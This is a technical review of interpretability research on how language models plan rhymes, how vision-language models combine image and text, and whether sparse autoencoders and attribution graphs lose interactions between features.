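In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and activation patching to find out where models store a rhyme and whether it moves. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Probes suggested that many of the larger models represent the rhyme at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme word. In ordinary text, a probe predicting a word that far ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequency, but at the line break of a couplet it did far better. Probes also did better at the line break than at the next position, and within each model family this gap was greatest in the largest model. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion.

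Ma and Rui got a different result with patching. They used pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its residual stream at one position and layer with the stream from the other prompt. They counted how often the second line ended in a word that rhymed with the other prompt's first line.

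In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the stream at the last word changed the rhyme when done in early layers, but stopped working around layer 30. Replacing it at the line break began to work at about the same depth, and the success rate peaked at 63% in layer 33. No other model showed this shift. When Ma and Rui replaced the stream at the line break in every layer at once, the new rhyme appeared in 67% of completions from Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% from any other model. A probe could decode the rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B, but that information had almost no effect on the output, since the replacement produced the new rhyme in only 2% of completions.

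Gemma-3-27B may not be unique, because Maar and colleagues could also steer the rhyme at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped later words from attending to the line break. It also did well when they blocked only the last word of the first line, but not when they blocked both. Either position can therefore supply the rhyme, which is the same OR relation as between a primary head and its backup.

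### The five heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They replaced head outputs at the line break with those from the other prompt. Replacing any single head in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. They also ranked the heads by their attention from the line break to the last word of the first line, and replaced the outputs of several of the highest-ranked heads at once.

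| Replaced at the line break | New rhyme |
|---|---:|
| Any single head | No measurable effect |
| Top 1, 2 or 3 heads | Near 0% |
| Top 5 heads | 46% |
| Top 5 heads, by path patching | 57% |
| Whole residual stream at the best layer | 63% |

The three highest-ranked heads put about 95 to 99% of their attention on the last word, but replacing all three had almost no effect. Replacing the top five brought the success rate to 46%, and replacing up to ten did not raise it further.

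Ma and Rui used path patching to isolate the route from the last word through the heads to the line break. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's stream replaced and recorded what each head sent to the line break. They then reran the original prompt, replacing only the chosen heads' outputs to the line break with the recorded ones. Doing this with five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole stream. Using random heads or heads that attend to the comma had no effect, and neither did directly replacing the outputs of feed-forward layers.

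Single heads have almost no effect on the rhyme, but five together change it about half the time. If we measure the effect as a percentage of completions, there must be some interaction, because five effects near zero can't add up to 46%. Although this looks like the high-order interaction that critics of interpretability have in mind, it could be of any order from two to five, and there are at least three ways to explain it.

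### Three readings of the result

All five heads may be needed, perhaps because each supplies a different part of the rhyme or because later neurons respond only when the outputs of all five agree. This would be a true fifth-order interaction, and stronger evidence for the dependence claim than any of the name-completion results.

Alternatively, the unpatched heads may outweigh the patched ones. Suppose each of the five heads carries the whole rhyme and adds one unit of support for it, while other routes from the last word add two units in total for the original rhyme. With three heads replaced, the original rhyme still leads by four units to three. With four replaced, the new rhyme leads by four to three, and with all five it leads by five to two. In this case, no particular head is necessary, and the heads mostly duplicate one another.

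A result from another task makes this reading more plausible. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. In several small models, patching the ten most important heads reproduced the entire effect or more. Disabling those heads reversed the effect, so the remaining heads had been working against it. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten heads accounted for only 28 to 40% of the effect. If planning rhymes works similarly, the few most important heads will account for less of it in larger models.

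The third possibility is that the heads' contributions might simply add up, with little visible effect until the total passes a threshold. A later neuron could create this threshold by ignoring weak signals, but converting scores into probabilities can also create one. Suppose the log-odds of the new rhyme start at −8 and each replaced head adds 1.57. The new rhyme then appears in 0.2% of completions with one head replaced, 0.8% with two, 3.6% with three, 15% with four and 46% with five. Ma and Rui had 100 completions per condition, so 3.6% would have been hard to tell from zero. Their results are therefore compatible with heads that don't interact on the log-odds scale.

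These explanations predict different results for other interventions. If the unpatched heads outweigh the patched ones, silencing the unpatched heads should allow three patched heads to succeed. If a later neuron responds only to strong signals, silencing the unpatched heads wouldn't help, but amplifying the three patched heads would. If all five heads are needed, neither intervention should work.

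### Why nested sets can't decide

Each of Ma and Rui's larger sets contains all the smaller ones, so the fourth and fifth heads never appear together without the top three. The heads are ranked by how much attention they pay to the last word, but a head can attend strongly to a word without copying anything useful from it. The fourth and fifth heads might therefore produce the whole effect as a pair, which would make the interaction second-order.

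The table compares three possible rules. Each gives the same result for the top three heads and for the top five, and no single head succeeds under any of them.

| Rule | Top 3 | Top 5 | 4th and 5th only | 2nd to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five are needed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any four are enough | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The 4th and 5th are enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five heads form 31 groups. Testing each head alone and then the top two, three, four and five together covers only 9 of them. The other 22 are nine pairs, nine groups of three and four groups of four. Telling these rules apart requires testing those 22 as well.

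With path patching, success fell from 57% with five heads to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen, even though each added head also carried information from the new last word. If every head simply promoted the rhyme it attended to, adding heads should not have reduced success. Some of the added heads may work against the word they attend to, as one of the layer-10 heads in GPT-2 small does when it lowers the correct name's margin.

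These percentages all come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Completions from the same pair share the same words, so 100 completions are much weaker evidence than 100 different couplets. When Ma and Rui replaced the whole stream at layer 33, success ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% interval around the average of 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The differences between 46%, 57% and 63% may therefore be due to chance. The average could also hide different mechanisms, for example if three heads were almost enough for one rhyme but another needed a sixth.

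The experiment also provides little evidence about backward planning, because the prompts that Ma and Rui list already contain the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they score only the final rhyme.

But the result is relevant to the erasure claim. Patching one head at a time would have missed all five heads. Ma and Rui found them by applying the same technique to groups of heads, so ordinary methods could detect the joint effect, at least in this case.

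### Built jointly, stored simply

The rhyme information at the line break may be simple, even if all five heads are needed to bring it there. Ma and Rui also steered Gemma-3-27B by adding a single vector at the line break. They computed the vectors from 100 prompts for each of ten rhymes, using the same kind of average difference as Maar and colleagues. Adding a vector in layers 30 to 40 produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95% of completions.

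Adding one direction at one position is enough to change the rhyme, without any adjustment to the five heads. Like the stored parity feature, a plan could take many components to assemble but only one direction to store.

The model may also need only a few components to use the plan. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to later words. They ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the old and new continuations.

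Steering has its own limits as evidence, because a vector that changes the output when researchers add it may not be one the model normally relies on. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information from the line break during ordinary writing. Maar and colleagues found that the model can rhyme without attending to the line break, which is a serious reason to doubt that it does.

To choose a good final word, the model must also combine the rhyme with the meaning of the sentence. In Gemma 2 9B, this seems to happen in feed-forward layers 30 to 39, which turn the copied rhyme into predictions of particular words. The model might add a score for sound to a score for meaning, as in the example of "laid", or it might need neurons that respond only to the two together. None of these studies measured the interaction between sound and meaning.

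## Do models of images and text combine the two sources or add them?

It is hard to test whether a model combines a rhyme's sound with a sentence's meaning or only adds the two, because both come from the same words. Images and text are easier to separate, because a researcher can change a picture without changing the question about it. A vision-language model is a language model that accepts both kinds of input, which researchers call modalities. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the words.

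### Four conditions

A cross-modal interaction is the part of a model's response to an image and a text together that remains after subtracting its responses to each alone. In the clearest case, neither the image nor the text supports the answer alone. Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and the question is "What colour is the square?" Neither the picture nor the question alone favours red or blue. If the picture shows a banana and the question is "What colour is the banana?", the question alone favours yellow, and so does a picture full of yellow. The table gives invented log-odds for the correct answer.

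| Model receives | Square | Banana |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Image only | 0 | 1 |
| Text only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 3 |

The interaction coefficient between the image and the text (the value with both, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither) is 4 for the square and 0 for the banana. A model could therefore answer the banana question correctly without relating the picture to the question.

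As with attention heads, counting right answers instead of measuring scores can make additive effects look like an interaction. *VLTest* (2026) looks for errors that appear only when the picture and the wording both change. In one case, a model called some donuts "brown" after a slight change to either the shading or the wording alone, but "yellow" after both changes. The study also examines the score margins between answers, which can show whether such an error involves a true interaction.

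### Replacing a model with its best additive version

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed removing the interaction from a model's scores and measuring how much accuracy is lost. The researcher runs the model on every text paired with every image in a test set, including pairs that don't belong together. The additive score for text t and image v is then

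(average score of t over all images) + (average score of v over all texts) − (average over all pairs).

We could add a second picture to the example of the square, with the colours swapped, and a second question, about the circle. The log-odds of "red" are then 4 for two of the four pairs and −4 for the other two. Every average is zero, so the additive version does no better than chance. The additive projection leaves a model's scores unchanged if the model only adds the two sources.

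Hessel and Lee applied the test to LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, on two sets of questions designed to require both sources. The projection lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%. These results are close to the evidence the dependence claim needs, because the projection removes only the interaction between image and text. However, the task was answering questions about pictures, not writing coherent text.

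By contrast, on seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, the projection barely lowered the score in six and lowered it by 2.4 points in the seventh. On one sentiment task, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model, but the better model's additive version still scored 80.7%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from processing the text or the image better on its own, rather than from interactions between them.

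An additive version can also reproduce some decisions that seem to need an interaction. For example, it can check whether two features are both present by adding them and testing whether the total passes a threshold. Hessel and Lee showed that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for one yes-or-no feature from each source, all except XOR and its opposite. With three features from each source, additive scores could not reproduce any of more than 5 million randomly chosen rules. So if the additive version is as accurate as the original model, the task doesn't need an interaction, but the model may still compute one.

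Newer models and tests have not removed the problem. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks under the four conditions, replacing an image or a question with one from another example. Only four benchmarks required both sources overall, including POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture. Models scored 26 points above chance on GQA with the text alone, and 41 points above chance on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, with the image alone. Larger models often relied more on single sources.

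### Synergy between images and text

Xiu and colleagues used partial information decomposition to measure how much information 26 open models get only by combining an image with a text. The models came from 11 families and had 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on MMBench, POPE, Reefknot (relations between objects) and PMC-VQA (medical images).

They recorded each model's probabilities for the possible answers with both inputs, with the text replaced by noise, and with the image replaced by noise. They then trained small networks to construct a hypothetical case in which the image and the text each have the same statistical relation to the answer as before, but together provide as little information about it as possible. Synergy is the information the two provide together in the original case minus this minimum.

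Synergy made up a larger share of the information on MMBench and POPE, while information from the text alone mattered more on Reefknot and PMC-VQA. The table shows how closely these quantities were related across models.

| Dataset | Accuracy and synergy | Accuracy and text-only information | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
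| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families relied more on synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. On MMBench, synergy was 1.11 bits in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 bits in Gemma 3 4B. Choosing among four answers takes at most 2 bits. But a model can use an image without synergy. On a question about a map of Massachusetts, Gemma strongly favoured "Vermont" when it had only the text and answered correctly once it had the map, yet the estimated synergy was zero.

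The high synergy on MMBench seems to conflict with Madaan and colleagues' finding that the image alone is often enough, probably because the two studies removed different things. Madaan and colleagues apparently left the answer options in place when they replaced the question, so a model could still match a picture of a dog to the option "dog". Xiu and colleagues replaced all the text with noise, including the options, and asked for a letter. Without the options, a model can't tell that a picture of a dog should favour "B", so almost everything the picture contributes counts as synergy, even if the question is unnecessary. POPE is better evidence, because both studies suggest that it requires the image and text together. But even on POPE, synergy doesn't show that the two interact in the model's scores, since simply adding their contributions can also produce it.

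Xiu and colleagues tracked synergy through the layers by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. This gave usable results for four of six models. Synergy usually appeared in the middle to late layers, dipped, and rose sharply at the last layer. The method may explain part of the final rise, because earlier layers don't have to store information in a form that the unembedding can decode.

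They also retrained two LLaVA-1.5 models. Synergy stayed low while only the projector was being trained and rose once the language model was also trained to follow instructions about images. The largest increase was in synergy for the 7-billion-parameter model and in text-only information for the 13-billion-parameter model. Part of these increases could come from learning the answer format. When a model gave the listed answers too little total probability, the researchers treated it as having no preference among them, which keeps all the information measures low.

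*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reports much less synergy in LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the last layer, synergy averaged 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6% (the abstract gives less than 2%), while information found only at the text positions made up about 81%. A total of 22.28 bits would be enough to choose among roughly 5 million answers, and the researchers advise caution about the absolute values.

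Their sources were the model's activations at image and text positions, not the original image and text. By the last layer, attention has copied information from the image to the text positions. If the model works out that the square is red and stores "red" at a text position, this method counts the answer as text-only information, even if finding it took a strong interaction between image and text. So both studies can be right about how much synergy there is. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the image in LLaVA-1.6, synergy on questions about relations rose by 26%, as we would expect if less image information had reached the text positions.

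### Patching the routes from image to answer

Patching can show which positions supply the answer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B the same question with two different pictures. While the model processed one picture, they replaced the activations at the question's words in every layer with those from its run on the other picture. The table shows how often the answer then matched the other picture.

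| Task | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Its position relative to another object | 98% | 91% |
| Its position in the picture | 0% | 90% |

When the model names an object, the last position reads the image positions directly, but when it relates two objects, it first moves information from the image to the question's words. Blocking the direct route hardly affected accuracy at naming objects, because the information still arrived through the words. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise but kept the words' activations from the real picture, the model still named all the shapes and 82% of the objects in photographs. This is another OR relation between backup routes, rather than an interaction between the content of the picture and the content of the question.

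*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaced activations in nine models on cases where the picture conflicts with the answer most likely from language alone. Replacing activations at the text positions changed at most 2% of answers. Replacing only those at the image positions reproduced 97 to 101% of the effect of replacing both in the LLaVA models, but 70% in Qwen2-VL. Much of the remaining 30% may require replacing both at once, which would be an interaction between image and text unless it results from counting changed answers instead of measuring scores.

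Researchers have also found small groups of important attention heads. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a handful of heads accounted for nearly all of the measured effect. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) set three heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero, and the model's accuracy fell to chance when it answered puzzles about visual relations directly. Accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so the generated text gave it another way to solve the puzzles.

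*Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the heads that contributed most to processing images and had another model judge the captions. The share judged accurate fell from 83% to 81% with 5 heads removed, 78% with 10 and 66% with 20. Removing the second ten heads reduced accuracy more than removing the first ten, although they ranked lower, which could be due to backups or to a threshold in the judgement. With 50 heads removed, the captions relied heavily on generic phrases. This suggests that the model lost the ability to use the image before it lost the ability to write, so the result only weakly supports the idea that coherence itself depends on combining modalities.

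*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) also applies the four-condition comparison, but to single heads inside a model, and sorts them mainly by how much image and text information they carry. A head counts as a "synergy head" if it carries a meaningful amount of information and isn't specific to either modality, so a synergy head may not have a large interaction between image and text.

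### Why two modalities can't show a high-order interaction

When the image is one component and the text is another, no interaction can be above second order. If an answer requires two particular image patches and three words, and is wrong when any of the five is missing, the interaction is fifth-order among patches and words but only second-order between modalities. A model that adds its image and text scores has no interaction between modalities, but it can still have high-order interactions among the words.

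The losses that Hessel and Lee measured on VQA 2.0 and GQA therefore show that some answers depend on image and text jointly, but not that many parts must act together. They also don't support the erasure claim, because swapping inputs was enough to reveal the interaction. Researchers have to divide the image and text into smaller units to find the interaction's order. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) measures interactions between pairs of patches and words in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In one example, two patches showing parts of a word on a sign interacted strongly with each other and with the word "town" in the caption. The study suggests that this may be a third-order interaction, but pairwise measurements can't confirm it.

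With a third modality, such as sound, we can test for third-order interactions even when each component is a whole modality. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024) treats two independent bits and their XOR as three modalities to show why measuring pairs is not enough. *The More, the Merrier* (2025) trained models on a version of this task. A model that learned only from pairs stayed at chance, about 3%, while methods designed to capture all three modalities jointly could solve it.

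That shows what training can achieve on an artificial task, but large models may not do the same with real recordings. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) measured synergy between sound and video in models that accept both along with text. Synergy was a small part of the information behind the models' answers, even on questions written to require both sources, and most of the information came from one source alone. If the models often combined sound, video and question in a third-order interaction, we would expect more synergy between sound and video given the question. The low synergy is therefore evidence against strong entanglement across all three modalities in these models, although the questions might have been easier to answer from one source than their writers intended.

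## Do sparse features and attribution graphs erase interactions?

Critics who make the erasure claim mostly mean sparse autoencoders and the attribution graphs that researchers build from similar networks. Both describe a model's activity as a sum, so they seem likely to lose interactions. But a method can lose an interaction in different ways. It erases the interaction if nobody could recover it from anything the method produces. It hides the interaction if the information is still there but the usual display omits it. It relocates the interaction if a combination of several components appears as one feature, as with the stored parity feature.

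### What a sparse autoencoder keeps

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x from one place in a model and computes

f = σ( W x + b )

x̂ = D f + c

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a list f of feature strengths, and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction (a column of D) and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the number of active features small, for example 64 out of 16,384. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

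Only the decoder is a plain sum. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first shows whether concept A is present and the second whether B is. An earlier layer has also computed whether both are present and stored the answer in the third. If the autoencoder has features only for A and B, it gives these results:

| Present | Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
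| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The interaction ends up in the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder also has a feature for "A and B" with the direction (0, 0, 1), the reconstruction is exact and the interaction becomes a single feature. So an additive decoder can represent an interaction that the model has already computed. But the autoencoder can't show how the model computed the interaction, because it describes only one place in the model.

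The encoder can also create a combined feature where the model has only a sum. Suppose the model never computed the third number, so that A and B together give (1, 1, 0). An encoder with a threshold can still have a feature with the direction (1, 1, 0) that becomes active only when both are present. Training rewards this because it takes one active feature instead of two. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that this pressure leads autoencoders to learn common combinations instead of the basic features. It also cites a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values learn substantially different features. A feature labelled "A and B" is therefore weak evidence that the model itself treats the combination specially.

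### What the reconstruction error contains

The error is usually substantial. Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of a 3-billion-parameter model, and it left about 14% of the variance unexplained. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

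The error also matters more than its size suggests. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that reconstruction errors changed a model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. Claflin repeated the test and got a factor of about 3. So the model must be using something that these autoencoders miss.

The model could be using interactions, or just ordinary features that the autoencoder never learned. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by predicting the autoencoder's error from the activation with a linear formula, and they could predict a large part of it. This suggests missing features, because if the autoencoder has no feature for a concept, its error contains that concept's direction in proportion to the concept's strength.

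O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from two Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder that sees only medical text can spend all its features on medicine. These explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on general text. To measure what remained, the researchers found the linear map M that best predicts the error, and calculated

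1 − R²( x, x̂ + M x )

which is the share of the activation's variance that neither the features nor the linear correction explains. The medical autoencoders had less linearly predictable error and a higher value on this measure. O'Neill and colleagues describe what is left as smaller and more purely non-linear. By their own formula, however, a higher value means that the non-linear part takes up more of the whole activation, so the total error shrank while its non-linear part apparently grew.

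Splitting the error into linear and non-linear parts does not isolate the missing interactions. In the table above, the error represents an interaction, yet a linear formula predicts it perfectly because it is the third number in the activation. An error can also be non-linear without any interaction. Suppose an activation stores a single concept with a strength s between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder's threshold ignores strengths below 0.3. The error is s below the threshold and zero above it. No linear formula fits that, even though the model only stored one number.

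The activation always equals the autoencoder's reconstruction plus the error, so the autoencoder erases nothing if the researcher keeps the error. Keeping only the list of features erases anything the dictionary has no feature for, whether or not it is an interaction.

### Features with more than one dimension

Representing some concepts takes more than one direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that several language models store the days of the week as points around a circle, and that moving a point around the circle changes the model's answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

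An additive decoder can reconstruct all seven points, for example by having a feature for each day. But nothing in a list of seven features says that they form a circle, or that the model can move around it. If a and b are two angles, the horizontal coordinate of their sum is

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

so moving around the circle by a variable amount requires products of coordinates, which are second-order interactions. The directions of the seven features still contain the circle, so the autoencoder hides this structure without erasing it.

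In 2024, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind raised a broader objection to what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that features account for everything a model represents and does. There is good evidence that models store many concepts as directions, but this hypothesis goes much further. Smith borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program did tend to do this, but no part of it represented that aim, and the tendency came from everything else the program did.

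Coherence could be a tendency of this kind, in which case no autoencoder, however good, would find a coherence feature. This is a good reason not to expect a complete explanation from a list of features, but it is not evidence of high-order interactions. A chess program that scores moves by adding up points for mobility, attack and control of the centre might well bring its queen out early, even though the scores don't interact.

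### Adding products to the decoder

If additive decoders miss something important, adding products of features to them should help. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the standard encoder and extended the decoder to

x̂ = c + D f + λ₂ Σ Bᵢⱼ fᵢ fⱼ + λ₃ Σ Γᵢⱼₖ fᵢ fⱼ fₖ

where the sums run over pairs and triples of features. Each pair has its own direction B, each triple has its own direction Γ, and λ₂ and λ₃ control how much they contribute. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples, far too many to learn separately. The researchers therefore built all these directions from a small shared set, which made the autoencoder for GPT-2 small only about 3% larger.

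The main example is "Starbucks". A standard autoencoder can give the company its own feature, but that feature doesn't encode how the company relates to stars or coffee. It can also represent the company as the sum of "star" and "coffee", but a text about astronomers on a coffee break would give the same sum. A product term lets the two features together add a third direction that neither adds alone.

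Koromilas and colleagues trained both types on four language models, using three methods to keep the features sparse. They tested how well a single feature could predict a label, such as the topic or language of a text. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected.

| Model | Standard decoder | With products | Gain |
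|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The overall gain is about 8 points, and it is smallest in the largest model. But it doesn't show that the language models use the added terms, because the test uses the feature strengths f, which come from an encoder without products. It shows that an autoencoder learns more informative single features when its decoder can combine them. When the test may use five features, the average gain falls to about 5.5 points, and with one of the sparsity methods on Gemma-2-2B, the standard autoencoder scores 7 points higher.

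The reconstruction error is more relevant to the erasure claim. A decoder with products can reproduce the standard one by setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero, so if activations contained a lot of structure that only products could capture, the error should have dropped clearly. It rose slightly in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell slightly in three and stayed the same in two. The products seem to capture some of what ordinary features already captured, but little that those features had missed.

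Two other results are also less informative than they look. The strength of a pair's product term was almost unrelated to how often the two features were active together (a correlation of 0.06). Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the terms capture meaning and not just co-occurrence, but arbitrary terms would also be unrelated to co-occurrence. In a steering experiment, they added the directions for two features to GPT-2's activations. Adding "Canada" and "oil", for example, made the model more likely to name the Keystone pipeline. Steering moved the intended word up the model's ranking in 71% of 324 combinations of prompt and concept. But they added only the two single directions, without a product term, so if anything the experiment shows that a sum can be enough for the later layers to compute the compound concept.

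Claflin's experiments lead to a similar conclusion, although Claflin interprets them differently. The first used an extra network to predict the error of a trained autoencoder from its features. The network had a linear part and a part that multiplied features. Together they removed about 23% of the error, with the linear part making up 95.5% of the correction and the products 4.5%.

Training everything together worked better and reduced the error by 41% compared with a standard autoencoder. It also reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9% with only the linear part, 8.6% with only the products and 51.9% with both. So the products helped on their own, but adding them to the linear part improved the reduction by just one percentage point. Claflin stresses that the products used only 3% of the parameters, but acknowledges that their overlap with the linear part may mean that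 most of the computation is low-order.

Claflin also looked for a joint effect on behaviour, using wording that varied in formality and emotion. Setting one of the new "integration" features to different strengths changed the scores of emotional words by amounts that depended on how formal the words were (p = 0.027). Claflin had chosen this feature from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to the combination of formality and emotion, so the result shows that such features can exist but does not show that they are common.

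Neither study tested a model with more than 3 billion parameters, and both examined one layer per model. Within those limits, the additive decoder seems to lose little information that products of its own features could restore. Most of a model's interactions probably occur in the steps that turn one layer's features into the next layer's.

### How an attribution graph is built

A transcoder has the same equations as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes a feed-forward layer's input x and learns to produce that layer's output. Its encoder therefore stands in for the layer's computation, and researchers can read from its weights which earlier features activate which later ones.

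Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the rabbit example. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one:

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) f(k)

where the sum runs over all layers k up to layer l. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold, in which case the input passes through unchanged.

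To build a graph for one prompt, they run the model and record everything. They then hold two things at their recorded values, the weights with which each head attends to earlier words and the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream. They also add the transcoder's errors back in as separate error nodes, so that every activation matches the original exactly. Once all this is fixed, the only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

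A(s→t) = f(s) · w(s→t)

where w adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The links into a feature add up exactly to its input.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. These first-letter features then activate features for writing "DAG".

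A threshold can create an interaction between features even when their contributions add exactly. Suppose two earlier features each contribute 1 to a later feature. The table compares thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5.

| Earlier features present | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction coefficient | 0 | 2 |

When both features are present, the graph is the same in both cases, showing two links of strength 1 into a later feature with a value of 2. The later feature adds its inputs in the first case and needs both in the second. The graph doesn't show this difference, but the transcoder still contains the threshold, so a researcher can recover the interaction by removing one input and running the feature again.

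### What frozen attention leaves out

Interactions through attention are a more serious problem. When a head copies something, the result is the product of the attention weight and the content, but the graph treats the weight as a constant.

In the sentence about Mary and her book, for example, a head at "she" might copy content of strength 5 from "Mary" with a weight of 0.8, giving a link of strength 4. Suppose that without a feature at "she" that directs attention to women's names, the weight would be only 0.1 and the link's strength 0.5. Most of the effect then depends on the two words together, but the graph attributes all of it to "Mary" and none to the feature at "she".

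The acronym graph may have a gap of this kind. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, although the model has to account for the N already written. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain.

Attribution graphs do erase these interactions. No link, threshold or error node in the graph represents them, and a better transcoder wouldn't recover them. The same is true of interactions through rescaling, including the part of self-repair in GPT-2 small that rescaling causes.

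But the loss comes from the choice to freeze attention, and researchers can undo that choice. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the vectors at the two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score(i, j) = Σ fₖ(i) · fₘ(j) · uₖₘ

where fₖ(i) is the strength of feature k at position i, fₘ(j) is the strength of feature m at position j, and uₖₘ is how strongly the head matches the two. Every term is a second-order interaction. Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used interactions between features to explain attention patterns and added them to the graphs.

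This makes the graphs much more complicated. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features at each word position, which gives about 10,000 products for one head and one pair of positions. The weight resulting from the score then multiplies the content, so a full account of what the head copies involves at least three features at once. Explaining why five heads in Gemma-3-27B attend to the rhyme word would require this part of the graph, because a graph with frozen attention shows only what the heads copy.

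### How well does the replacement match the model?

With the error nodes included, the graph matches the model's activations perfectly by construction, so testing the transcoder without them is more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder and let attention run as usual, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better.

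The other half of the cases shows how serious errors can become when they build up over many layers. Attribution graphs compensate for these errors with error nodes, but those nodes have no incoming links. If the transcoder misses a joint effect that a layer computes, the graph shows the effect's later influence but not what produced it.

The researchers then prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. They typically keep a tenth of the nodes, which lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Pruning keeps what has a large effect on the output, so many weak contributions could disappear even if they matter together. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about the long tail applies here. But pruning doesn't erase these contributions, because they remain in the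 full graph.

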